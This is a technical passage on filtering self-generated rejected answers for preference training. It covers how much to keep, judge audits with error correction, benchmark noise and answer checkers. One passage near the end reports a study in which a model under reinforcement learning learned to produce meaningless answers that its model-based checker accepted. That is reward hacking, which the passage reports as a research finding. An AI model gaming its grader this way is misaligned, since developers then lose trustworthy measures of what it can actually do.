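$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets have the same mix and grows as their mixes become more different. For example, if the reward-model filter's true negatives are half hard and half weak, and the similarity filter's are one quarter hard and three quarters weak, the divergence is 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) + 0.75 log(0.75/0.5), or about 0.13.

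Without filtering, the true negatives were very close to the ideal mix, but they came with many false negatives. As the share kept approached zero, false negatives became much rarer, but the true negatives moved away from the ideal mix and included fewer hard ones. Liu and colleagues chose 25% as a compromise.

A close match is almost guaranteed without filtering, because both methods draw at random from the same 32 responses. Once the false negatives are set aside, the two sets differ only in how much weight each prompt gets. The drift when only a small share is kept is more informative, but it is harmful only if the natural mix of true negatives is the best one to train on, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

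Low quality alone probably doesn't explain the decline. If similarity ranked answers exactly by quality, the lowest two of 32 would average about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, and Xiao and colleagues found no loss from rejecting answers that poor. But a similarity ranking puts different answers last than a reward model does. The answers it puts last tend to be off-topic, unusual in form or broken.

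### Whether losing near-misses causes the decline

A later experiment on programming problems gives a reason to doubt that lost near-misses are the cause. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They ran every program to check that the preferred one in each pair was correct and the rejected one failed at least one test, so mislabelling is unlikely to have affected the results.

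For the 14-billion-parameter model, they generated eight candidate programs per prompt and varied which one served as the rejected answer. For one dataset, they more often chose programs to which the model gave a low probability before DPO, and for the other, programs with a high probability. They used only prompts for which the selected programs passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths.

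When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the candidates, using the less likely programs as the rejected answers led to a 63.14% success rate on new problems, compared with 61.88% for the more likely ones. The less likely programs also gave better results with every other source of candidates. Cai and colleagues think the more likely wrong programs are often so similar to the correct program that they provide little contrast.

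Other tests used rejected answers that were much worse than ordinary mistakes. Gibberish of the same length as a real program gave little gain over further supervised training on the correct programs, except for the smallest model. Wrong programs written for a different prompt did better than gibberish at all four model sizes, by up to 1.28 points. Those programs kept some of their benefit even with their tokens shuffled. An off-topic rejected answer could therefore be useful, as long as it was made of code.

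If chat models behave similarly, keeping a very small share might do harm because garbled text would make up more of it. Self-Contrast doesn't exclude unlikely tokens when sampling, so a few of the 32 responses may well be garbled, and the filter would place them near the bottom of the ranking. In that case, a developer could remove the garbled responses and still keep a small share, instead of keeping a larger one to dilute them.

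This is only a possibility, because the probability of a program isn't the same as its similarity to a target, and chat answers share less structure with one another than programs do. In the earlier code-completion experiment, the easiest wrong answers also caused a clear loss, although they were real completions. Comparing a 1/16 share with and without its garbled responses would test this possibility directly.

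### Why HH-RLHF got 75%

On HH-RLHF, Liu and colleagues tested keeping only 100%, 75% and 50%, each with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rejected answers per prompt. They chose 75% to represent their method, and the worked example for this dataset in their published code also keeps 75%. Neither the paper nor the code explains why they chose 75% or why they did not test 25%.

If only precision mattered, it would be better to keep less than 75% of the responses. Before DPO, Starling-RM-7B-alpha scored the fine-tuned model's answer above the target on 40% of the HH-RLHF test prompts. If the training prompts are similar, about 60% of all responses are true negatives. A filter that keeps 75% could then reach a precision of at most 0.60/0.75, or 80%, even with a perfect ranking. A filter that keeps 50% could remove every false negative if the ranking were perfect.

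Any explanation for the choice is therefore conjecture. Liu and colleagues may have avoided 25% because a quarter of 32 responses is only 8, too few for the runs with 16 rejected answers, while half is 16. However, they also mention sampling 64 responses for those runs, and a quarter of 64 is 16, which would have been enough.

The targets may explain why keeping 75% was better than keeping 50%. An HH-RLHF target is the answer a person preferred out of two, which may both have been mediocre. Similarity to a mediocre answer is weak evidence of quality, and better responses may look quite different from it. In that case, a stricter cut discards many responses without removing many false negatives. The differences between runs could also be partly random.

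### How far to trust the 25%

The evidence for 25% comes from one 2024 paper that tested models with 7 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published a replication since. The nearest independent evidence is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which pairs of dissimilar answers gave better results than pairs of similar ones. In one dataset they compared halves, and in another they compared pairs chosen from about three answers to each question. Neither comparison varied the share kept, so the results support some filtering but don't show whether keeping 25% is better than keeping 10% or 50%. Zhang and colleagues also mention that the developers of Llama 3 filtered out similar samples, but without reporting the details.

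Liu and colleagues apparently chose the shares on the same benchmarks they used for their main results. They used MT-Bench both to compare shares and to compare Self-Contrast with other methods. On HH-RLHF, they picked 75% after plotting win rates on the test set. Choosing the best of several settings this way makes the winner look better than it is. With five equally good settings, the highest score will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above their true level. If the random variation in an MT-Bench score has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, luck alone would add about 0.12 points. In the main results, with one rejected answer per prompt, filtering to 25% scored only about 0.2 points higher than not filtering.

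Another weakness is that the reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha, was trained on the rankings in Nectar, and Liu and colleagues used the top-ranked answer to each Nectar prompt as the target. The reward model therefore probably scores these targets highly because of its training, which would make the measured precision on Nectar too high at every share. The trend across shares may still be right, since the same bias affects them all.

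Cut-offs in this field often rest on less evidence than this. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations, starts from 5,733 self-generated pairs. It measures each pair by the difference between the log-probabilities of its two answers and keeps about the central 95%, dropping both extremes. The paper justifies this figure as a balance between quality and quantity, and as consistent with statistical convention. But that convention describes where most values in a distribution lie, so it doesn't show which pairs a model learns from.

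The exact share kept may not matter much either, because the rejected answer had little influence on the results of Pan and colleagues. A developer with poor targets may gain more from improving them than from adjusting the share.

### Four groups of responses

An invented example shows how there can be a best share of responses to keep, and why that share differs between datasets. Suppose a developer ranks a model's 32 responses to a prompt by similarity to the target and splits them into four groups of eight. From most to least similar, the groups contain 6, 4, 2 and 1 acceptable answers, leaving 2, 4, 6 and 7 true negatives.

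| Kept share | Responses kept | Acceptable answers | True negatives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 13 | 19 | 59% |
| 75% | 24 | 7 | 17 | 71% |
| 50% | 16 | 3 | 13 | 81% |
| 25% | 8 | 1 | 7 | 88% |

Each cut is less efficient than the one before. Dropping the nearest group removes six acceptable answers and two true negatives. Going from keeping 50% to keeping 25% removes only two more acceptable answers, along with six more true negatives. At 25%, the filter has discarded 12 of the 19 true negatives, including all those most similar to the target.

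If training uses only one rejected answer per prompt, discarding true negatives matters only if it changes how useful the remaining ones are, because seven are still plenty to draw from. By the earlier formula, the average DPO update grows in proportion to precision if everything else stays the same, so the three cuts increase it by 19%, 15% and 8%. The last cut is worthwhile only if it lowers the average usefulness of a true negative by less than about 7%.

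We assume a true negative has a usefulness of 1 in either of the two nearest groups and 0.9 in the third. An acceptable answer gets 0 because its effect roughly cancels out on average. The table shows the average usefulness of a randomly drawn rejected answer for two possible values of a true negative in the farthest group.

| Kept share | Farthest group worth 0.6 | Farthest group worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
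| 100% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.53 | 0.70 |

In the first case, usefulness rises and then falls, as model quality did for Liu and colleagues, and the best share is 50%. In the second, 25% is slightly better than the other three shares. The best share switches between 50% and 25% when a true negative in the farthest group is worth about 0.77. Nobody has measured these values for a real dataset, and they would depend on the model as well as the prompts. An audit can therefore measure the precision at each share, but finding the best share takes a training run.

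A developer who wants more rejected answers per prompt should sample more responses and keep the same share of them. This gives more answers at the same precision, whereas raising the share would add answers from a group with more false negatives.

### Easy prompts and the limit on precision

The four-group example assumes a prompt that the model often gets wrong. Easy prompts may have too few bad answers to fill the kept share. Precision is then at most $(1-q)/a$, the limit given earlier, where $q$ is the fraction of a prompt's responses that are acceptable.

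If 29 of 32 responses are acceptable, only three are true negatives. A filter that keeps eight responses must keep at least five acceptable ones, so its precision is at most 3/8, or 37.5%. If similarity is unrelated to quality on that prompt, the expected precision is 3/32, or about 9%.

An average over the dataset can hide this problem. Suppose 10% of responses are acceptable on half of the prompts and 90% on the other half. Overall, half of the responses are unacceptable, which would be enough for perfect precision if the 25% kept could come from any prompt. When 25% is kept for each prompt, precision can reach 100% on the hard prompts but only 40% on the easy ones, where just 10% of responses are unacceptable. Average precision therefore can't exceed 70%, however good the ranking is.

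A developer can skip the easy prompts or set a separate share for each prompt. Skipping them loses little, because the model already answers them well. With separate shares, the developer keeps at most $1-q$ of a prompt's responses, and preferably fewer, because the ranking is imperfect. For the prompt with 29 acceptable responses, the limit is three. Lowering the share for the whole dataset is a poor remedy, because a share small enough for the easy prompts would discard most of the useful answers to the hard ones.

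Both remedies require an estimate of $q$ for each prompt, which similarity to the target doesn't provide. A judge model could rate a few responses per prompt, but that would only show whether $q$ is very high or very low. If eight randomly chosen responses are all acceptable, up to 31% of the model's answers to that prompt could still be bad, at 95% confidence. Rating eight responses for each of 18,000 prompts would also take 144,000 judgements, which could instead be used directly to reject the answers that the judge rated as bad.

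It takes less work to rate responses on a few hundred prompts, find out which kinds of prompt are easy for the model, and skip those kinds. Questions with one well-known answer are likely to be easy.

### Auditing the rejected answers

For a new dataset, a developer can audit a few candidate shares, such as 100%, 50%, 25% and 10%, before training. The audit needs a written definition of "acceptable", since an answer that passes as correct may still be worse than its target. At each share, the developer draws 200 prompts at random and one rejected answer per prompt, as training would. A judge model then flags the answers it considers acceptable.

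Because the shares overlap, labelling answers from each quarter of the ranking is more efficient than auditing each share separately. Suppose the candidate shares are 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%. Labelling 200 answers from each quarter takes 800 labels, the same as auditing 200 from each share, but the estimate for the 50% share then uses 400 labels instead of 200, and the estimate for the unfiltered set uses all 800. The developer also learns how many acceptable answers each cut removes, as in the four-group example.

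Two hundred labels are enough to reveal only large differences in precision. In that example, a developer could easily distinguish 59% from 81%, but would often fail to distinguish 81% from 88% without about 500 labels at each share. The extra labelling may not be worth the effort for such a small difference, since the developer will need a training run to choose between neighbouring shares anyway.

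### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The share of flagged answers is a biased estimate of the share of false negatives, because the judge makes mistakes in both directions. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity, $S_e$, is the probability that it flags an answer that really is acceptable. Specificity, $S_p$, is the probability that it leaves a true negative unflagged. If the true share of false negatives is $\varepsilon$, the expected share of flagged answers is

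$$f = S_e\,\varepsilon + (1-S_p)(1-\varepsilon).$$

Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from research on disease testing:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{f + S_p - 1}{S_e + S_p - 1}.$$

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the same derivation and points out that the estimator fails when the judge is as likely to flag a bad answer as an acceptable one. The denominator is then zero, and the flags carry no information.

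Suppose the judge flags 25% of 200 rejected answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected share of false negatives is (0.25 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%. The correction is small because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. If the same judge flagged only 8% of answers, the estimate would fall to 3.5%, less than half the raw figure. If it flagged fewer than 5%, the formula would give a negative number, which means there are too few false negatives to measure with this judge.

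To find the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people need to label some answers that the judge has also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty from these human labels in the confidence interval. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, their 95% interval is

$$\hat\varepsilon \pm \frac{1.96}{S_e+S_p-1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{(1-\hat\varepsilon)^2 S_p(1-S_p)}{m_0} + \frac{\hat\varepsilon^2 S_e(1-S_e)}{m_1}},$$

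where $n$ is the number of audited answers. People have labelled $m_0$ answers as bad and $m_1$ as acceptable. If the judge's accuracy is known exactly, only the first term under the root remains, and the interval in the example runs from roughly 16% to 31%. With 100 human-labelled answers of each kind, it widens to about 15% to 32%.

In the example, the specificity term is more than five times the sensitivity term, because most rejected answers really are bad. A developer should therefore devote most of the human labelling to bad answers. Lee and colleagues propose starting with about ten good and ten bad answers, estimating the error rates, and then calculating how to divide the remaining labelling between the two.

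If the audit includes several answers to the same prompt, they are not independent, and the formula makes the interval too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with the same problem in an analysis of reviews of 82 scientific papers. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, and each time they redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity and repeated the correction. For a preference dataset, the developer would resample whole prompts.

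### Checking the judge at each share

A judge can be accurate on one set of answers and poor on another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with Youden's index, $J = S_e + S_p - 1$, the denominator of the correction. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. At 0.09, the uncertainty from 200 flags alone would be about 64 percentage points in either direction.

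Fiedler also found that using one set of error rates for both models could make the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. A developer comparing kept shares faces the same danger because each share contains different kinds of answers. A judge that sees the target may accept wrong answers that nearly copy it and reject correct answers in an unusual form. The similarity filter makes the same mistakes, so the judge could make the filter look effective when it isn't.

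Suppose 25% of answers are acceptable in both the nearest and the farthest quarter, so the filter achieves nothing. Suppose also that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.80 in the nearest quarter, and that these values are swapped in the farthest. It would flag 39% of the nearest answers as acceptable and 22% of the farthest. Correcting both figures with the average error rates widens the false gap, to 36% and 14%. Using each quarter's own error rates gives the correct figure of 25% for both.

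The human labels should therefore cover every part of the ranking, with the judge model's error rates estimated separately for each part. If there are too few labels for that, it is safer to skip the judge model and have people judge 200 answers at the two most promising shares.

### Choosing by short training runs

The audit can rule out shares with too many false negatives, but it cannot measure how much a model learns from the remaining answers. To measure that, the developer trains one model for each of the two or three best candidate shares and another on unfiltered answers. All runs should use the same prompts, targets, number of pairs and training settings. A few thousand prompts may be enough for a first comparison. Repeating each run with a different random seed shows how much the scores vary by chance.

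The developer then compares the models' answers on prompts not used in training. The judge should be a different model from the one used in the audit, or a group of people, so that the same mistakes don't influence both stages. To avoid the selection effect described above, the developer should choose the share using one set of held-out prompts and report its performance on another.

If two shares give results that differ by no more than the variation between seeds, the larger share is the better default when training uses many rejected answers per prompt, because it leaves more to choose from. If training uses only one or two per prompt, the share with higher precision is better. The audit needs repeating whenever the model, the targets or the embedding model changes, and before each new round of self-play, because a better model produces more acceptable answers at every share.

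## What filtered negatives gained in training, and how many to use

Liu and colleagues tested Self-Contrast in 2024 by training Mistral-7B on 16,000 to 18,000 prompts from each of three datasets. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning alone, with one round of SPIN, and with standard DPO on ranked pairs. UltraChat has no rankings, so for that comparison they trained the DPO model on UltraFeedback, which has different prompts.

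| Training | MT-Bench, UltraChat | MT-Bench, Nectar | GSM8K, UltraChat | GSM8K, Nectar | Win rate, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.90 | 6.78 | 38.7% | 41.2% | 40.02% |
| Standard DPO | 6.64 | 7.22 | 40.6% | 46.7% | 80.74% |
| SPIN, one round | 6.55 | 7.06 | 38.1% | 46.3% | 78.53% |
| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 6.75 | 7.28 | 37.3% | 47.5% | 82.26% |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 | 37.6% | 47.9% | 83.72% |
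| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 | 38.2% | 46.6% | 85.45% |

The HH-RLHF win rate is the share of 2,600 test prompts on which Starling-RM-7B-alpha scored the model's answer above the target. GSM8K is a test of arithmetic word problems.

### The gain from the filter alone

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SPIN and Self-Contrast with one negative differ only in that Self-Contrast first drops the responses most similar to the target. Both pair each target with one response from the fine-tuned model and train for a single round with the same optimiser. Filtering raised the MT-Bench score by 0.20 on UltraChat and 0.22 on Nectar, and the HH-RLHF win rate by 3.73 points. It also moved the results from slightly below standard DPO to slightly above it on all three datasets.

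The filter did not help everywhere. On UltraChat, the GSM8K score fell from 38.1% to 37.3%, further below the model's 38.7% before any DPO. The average over six knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, going from 59.1 to 58.9 on UltraChat and from 63.3 to 63.4 on Nectar.

The arithmetic loss could easily be chance, as could the 1.2-point GSM8K gain on Nectar. The test has 1,319 problems, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The filter discards near-misses, such as a solution with one wrong sum, and this might explain the loss, but the filter was just as strict on Nectar, where the score rose.

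### How large a difference has to be

A model's MT-Bench score is the average of only 160 grades. If four answers rose from a grade of 1 to a grade of 9, they would add 32 points in total, which is enough to raise the average by 0.2.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because both find the same questions hard. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on a question, the average difference over $N$ questions has to exceed

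$$1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

to be significant at the usual 95% level. With 80 two-part questions, a gain of 0.2 passes only if $s_d$ is below about 0.9 points. That would require two separately trained models to get nearly the same grade on most questions. If $s_d$ were 2, which seems more realistic on a ten-point scale, the difference would have to exceed 0.44. The improvement from fine-tuning alone to SPIN on UltraChat, 0.65 points, clears that bar, but the filter's own gain does not. Its similar size on two datasets counts for something, though both results rest on the same 80 questions.

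Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, measured how well MT-Bench separates models. They computed a 95% confidence interval for the score of each of 20 leading models of the time, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo. The intervals did not overlap for only 22.6% of model pairs, compared with 83.2% on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Requiring non-overlapping intervals is a strict test, but those models also differed far more than two versions of Mistral-7B do.

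The judge also adds noise. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) reports that the same model often got different scores on the same MT-Bench question. Changing the judge affects scores even more. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), one model's answers averaged 3.36 with GPT-4 as the judge and 2.48 with GPT-4 Turbo. The MT-Bench scores in the table are therefore comparable with one another but not with scores from other papers.

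The HH-RLHF result is much stronger because the test has 2,600 prompts. Wang found that on many benchmarks the difference between two models' scores varies about as much as one model's score. By that rule of thumb, the filter's gain of 3.73 points is more than four times its standard error of about 0.8 points.

However, this standard error leaves out the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated a training recipe and changed only the random seed, the scores varied about twice as much as the choice of 1,000 test questions would explain. Nobody has measured this for Self-Contrast, and Liu and colleagues give one score per setting with no error bars. If repeated runs on HH-RLHF had a standard deviation of more than about 1.2 points, the gain of 3.73 would no longer be significant.

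A developer repeating the comparison can reduce some of this noise with little extra compute, though this doesn't replace repeated training runs. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of single answers can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging several answers to each problem lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

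### From one negative to sixteen

The HH-RLHF win rate rose steadily with more rejected answers per target, from 82.26% with one to 83.72% with eight and 85.45% with sixteen. The total gain of 3.19 points is about four standard errors, again not counting variation between runs. A reward model judged the wins, so people might not see the same improvement.

Results on the other datasets, UltraChat and Nectar, give less support for using many negatives. Going from one negative to eight raised the MT-Bench score by 0.13 on UltraChat and 0.11 on Nectar, and going from eight to sixteen changed it by −0.01 and +0.02 respectively. All these differences are well within the noise. On both datasets, the average over the six knowledge and reasoning tests rose with eight negatives and fell with sixteen. On Nectar it was 63.4 with one negative, 64.0 with eight and 63.3 with sixteen, the same as SPIN's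 score.

Liu and colleagues found that using enough unfiltered responses as negatives also beat standard DPO, even though many of those responses were acceptable answers. A developer without a suitable embedding model can therefore still benefit from sampling more responses.

The batch size grows in proportion to the number of negatives, so with 16,000 prompts every run takes 125 training steps, and a run with sixteen negatives processes sixteen times as many pairs as a run with one. Liu and colleagues did not give the single-negative model the same amount of training, for example by making sixteen passes over the prompts with a new rejected answer each time. The experiment therefore can't show whether using several negatives at once is better than using the same number one at a time.

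The runs with sixteen negatives also draw them from 64 sampled responses instead of 32. When the filter keeps 25% of responses, 32 leave only eight, so a run with eight negatives must use them all, even if one is a duplicate or garbled. The larger sample probably makes little difference to the results, because the lowest quarter of 64 responses should resemble the lowest quarter of 32. On HH-RLHF, the sample may not have grown at all. The filter there keeps 75%, so 32 responses leave 24, and the example commands that Liu and colleagues published draw all sixteen negatives from those.

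With other losses, adding more negatives can make results worse. *DynamicPO* (2026) trains recommender systems with variants of DPO that set one preferred item against several rejected ones. With one variant, DMPO, recommendations got worse once the number of negatives passed a certain point, although the training loss kept falling. Another, S-DPO, was more robust. Self-Contrast splits its negatives into ordinary pairs, so the result may not carry over, but it is a good reason to choose the number of negatives by a held-out score rather than by the training loss.

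Compute also limits how many negatives to use. Training on a token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, plus two for the reference model, while generating a token takes two. For prompts and responses of average Nectar length, Self-Contrast with one negative needs about 3.3 times as much arithmetic as a round of SPIN, and nearly all of the extra is for sampling. Eight negatives need about 9.5 times as much as SPIN, and sixteen need about 19 times as much. One filtered negative is sensible for a first run. Eight are worth trying if there is enough compute, but only the HH-RLHF win rate supports using sixteen.

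### The theorem behind the extra negatives

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that extra negatives can substitute for extra preference pairs. Each pair gives a noisy estimate of the ideal update $\mu_1 - \mu_2$, the average update when all rejected answers are true negatives. The noise comes from variation among preferred answers and among rejected ones. Adding more rejected answers to the same preferred answer averages out the noise from the rejected side, but the noise from the preferred answer remains.

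Let $\sigma_1^2$ be the variance of the preferred answer's part of the update, $\sigma_2^2$ the variance of the rejected answer's part, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. An average over $l$ ordinary pairs has the variance

$$\frac{1}{l}\left(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2\right),$$

while one target with $m$ negatives has the variance

$$\sigma_1^2 + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{m} - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

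The theorem depends on a ratio that they call the negative exploiting potential:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

(This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in SPIN's loss.) Without correlation, $\lambda$ is the fraction of a pair's noise that comes from the rejected answer. One target with $m$ negatives is at least as precise as $l$ ordinary pairs if

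$$m \ge \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \frac{1}{l} - 1}, \qquad \text{provided that } l < \frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

Suppose the variances are 1 for preferred answers and 9 for rejected ones, with no correlation. Then $\lambda = 9/10 = 0.9$. To match five ordinary pairs, a developer needs 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2 − 1) = 9 negatives. The variance is then 2 either way, since 1 + 9/9 = 10/5 = 2. No number of negatives can match more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 pairs, because adding negatives doesn't reduce the preferred answer's variance of 1. If preferred answers varied as much as rejected ones, $\lambda$ would be 0.5 and the limit would be two pairs.

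The published proof contains two slips. The theorem compares the expected errors of the two estimates, but both are zero, because each estimate is right on average. What the proof actually compares is their variances. Liu and colleagues also print one inequality the wrong way round, as

$$\frac{1}{m} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1 - \frac{1}{l}\right).$$

In the example, this would mean at most nine negatives instead of at least nine. The sign should be $\le$, and the condition on $m$ they derive from it is correct.

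A more serious weakness is the assumption that rejected answers to the same prompt vary independently. They come from one model answering one question, so they often share a mistake or an opening sentence. If their contributions to the update have pairwise correlation $r$, the variance of their average is $\sigma_2^2\,(r + (1-r)/m)$, which never falls below $r\sigma_2^2$. The table shows how many ordinary pairs one target can match in the example, for independent negatives and for an assumed correlation of 0.3.

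| Negatives per target | Pairs matched, independent negatives | Pairs matched, $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.7 |

A modest correlation removes most of the benefit of using more than eight negatives. Because the theorem assumes independence, it also fails when $\rho$ is larger than $\sigma_1/(2\sigma_2)$, which is one sixth in the example. $\lambda$ then exceeds 1, and with enough negatives the formula gives an impossible negative variance. At $\rho = 0.3$ this happens with twelve or more negatives.

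Liu and colleagues compared the theory with experiment by training standard DPO on more and more ranked pairs from Nectar. On MT-Bench, Self-Contrast with many negatives was competitive with DPO on three times as many ranked pairs. Each further negative also helped less, which they connect with the limit of $1/(1-\lambda)$. However, the theorem only limits how far the noise can fall, and a test score can level off for other reasons. Extra ranked pairs also bring new prompts and targets, which can teach a model things that no number of bad answers to the old prompts would.

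### Noise and false negatives

The theorem assumes that every rejected answer is a true negative. If a share $\varepsilon$ of them are acceptable, the average update shrinks by the factor $1-\varepsilon$ derived earlier, regardless of how many negatives each target has.

With the earlier variances of 1 and 9, this error can outweigh the noise. If the ideal update has a size of 2 and 30% of the rejected answers are acceptable, the average update is 1.4, and the squared error from the shortfall is 0.36. With one negative per prompt, the variance from noise in a batch of 128 prompts is 10/128, or about 0.08. Sixteen independent negatives per prompt reduce that variance to about 0.01 but don't change the squared error. Halving the share of false negatives cuts the squared error to 0.09. This comparison depends on the invented size of 2 and on an unchanged learning rate.

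The measured gains are at least compatible with this. On all three datasets, filtering a single negative added more than going from one filtered negative to sixteen (0.20 against 0.12 points on UltraChat, 0.22 against 0.13 points on Nectar, and 3.73 against 3.19 percentage points on HH-RLHF). The differences between these gains are too small to be reliable, but filtering took a fraction of the computation that the extra negatives did.

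## Other ways to separate acceptable answers from bad ones

Embedding similarity is an indirect sign of whether an answer is acceptable. A developer who can test the answers directly should usually do so, as Xie did by running spreadsheet formulas. The other methods available depend on what the developer already has, such as reference answers, preference data or an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

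### Checking the final answer

Mathematics problems often come with a reference answer, which a rule-based checker can compare with the final answer in each response. These checkers recognise many equivalent forms of an answer, but not all. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how many correct answers Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, marks as wrong. They sampled four responses from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for each of the more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math-RL-Verified dataset.

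Prime Verifier marked as wrong 226,000 responses that gave a final answer in the required format. Xu and colleagues had two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok 3 mini, recheck these responses, and counted a response as correct only if both models accepted it. By this test, 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. If a developer used Prime Verifier's verdicts to pick rejected answers, about the same share of those answers would be false negatives.

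Over 38% of the responses marked wrong were false negatives. The paper's abstract gives this figure as a share of "model-generated responses", which sounds like all responses. The checker wrongly failed less than 9% of all the responses, which numbered about a million.

Xu and colleagues also checked 200 of the 87,000 responses by hand and found one error, an accuracy of 99.5%. But they drew this sample only from responses that both models had accepted, so it doesn't measure how many correct answers one or both models rejected. The true share may therefore be higher than 38.5%. On the other hand, their generous standard of equivalence accepts 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, which a developer who wants exact answers would count as wrong.

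The most common cause of a wrong verdict was ordinary language in the response or the reference, such as "odd" where the reference was "Any odd number of participants". Differences in formatting and notation came next, so the checker could reject "k < −5" when the reference gave the same range as an interval. More rules would fix some of these cases, but the paper lists 31 kinds of them.

### Training with a better checker

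Xu and colleagues tested the effect of false negatives on training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model gives eight answers to a prompt, the checker scores each 1 or 0, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected all eight answers to 50% of the prompts, while the two language models did so for only 35%. For the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, the model had produced at least one correct answer but Prime Verifier gave it no credit.

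Running two large models on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Xu and colleagues trained a small one, also called TinyV, to do the same job. It has 1.5 billion parameters and outputs only "True" or "False". It runs only on answers that Prime Verifier has rejected, and it adds about 6% to the training time.

With TinyV, the average score over four mathematics tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, where scores rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points respectively. Xu and colleagues selected the problems in that test because Prime Verifier had marked a correct answer to each one wrong. Over the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Prime Verifier graded those three tests, and its errors may hide part of the gain.

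The training questions were also ones the checker had made mistakes on, so the benefit on an ordinary dataset would probably be smaller. Xu and colleagues expect similar results with DPO but did not test it. TinyV checks only the final answer, so it accepts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

### Why stronger models make checking harder

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the recall of three rule-based checkers, which is the share of correct answers they accept. The reference verdicts came from GPT-4o and agreed closely with human ones. On answers from a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 across four mathematics datasets. On WebInstruct-Verified, which also covers subjects such as physics and finance, recall was only 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58 for the three checkers. The checkers hardly ever accepted a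 wrong answer.

Recall alone doesn't give the share of false negatives in a rejected set, because that also depends on how often the model is right. If a fraction $c$ of its answers are correct and the checker has recall $R$ and accepts no wrong answers, the share of false negatives among the answers it fails is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{c(1-R)}{c(1-R) + (1-c)}.$$

If a checker has a recall of 0.95, correct answers make up 10% of the rejected set when the model is right 70% of the time, but 31% when it is right 90% of the time. If recall is 0.47 and the model is right 70% of the time, they make up 55%. So a checker that was good enough for one model can produce a poor rejected set for a stronger one. Huang and colleagues found that recall also fell as the models that wrote the answers got stronger, which raises the share of correct answers in the rejected set further.

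### What model-based checkers get wrong

Like Xu and colleagues, they had a language model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. The best checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose, accepted 86% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, and about 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Even a model of the same size without this training helped when used in reinforcement learning. It raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 but increased training time by about 26%.

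A checker that did better on a fixed set of answers could still do worse in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the untrained checker, raising its average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. After about 450 training steps, however, the model being trained with this checker had learned to give meaningless answers that the checker accepted, and the model's real accuracy fell. The model's best score was 55.6, hardly better than with rules alone. A checker that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did not fail in this way.

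This risk is much smaller when a developer uses the checker only to clean a set of rejected answers. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, that answer drops out of the dataset, and training never rewards the model for producing it because the preferred answer remains the target. The risk returns if the developer uses accepted answers as new targets, particularly over several rounds.

### Reward models and judges

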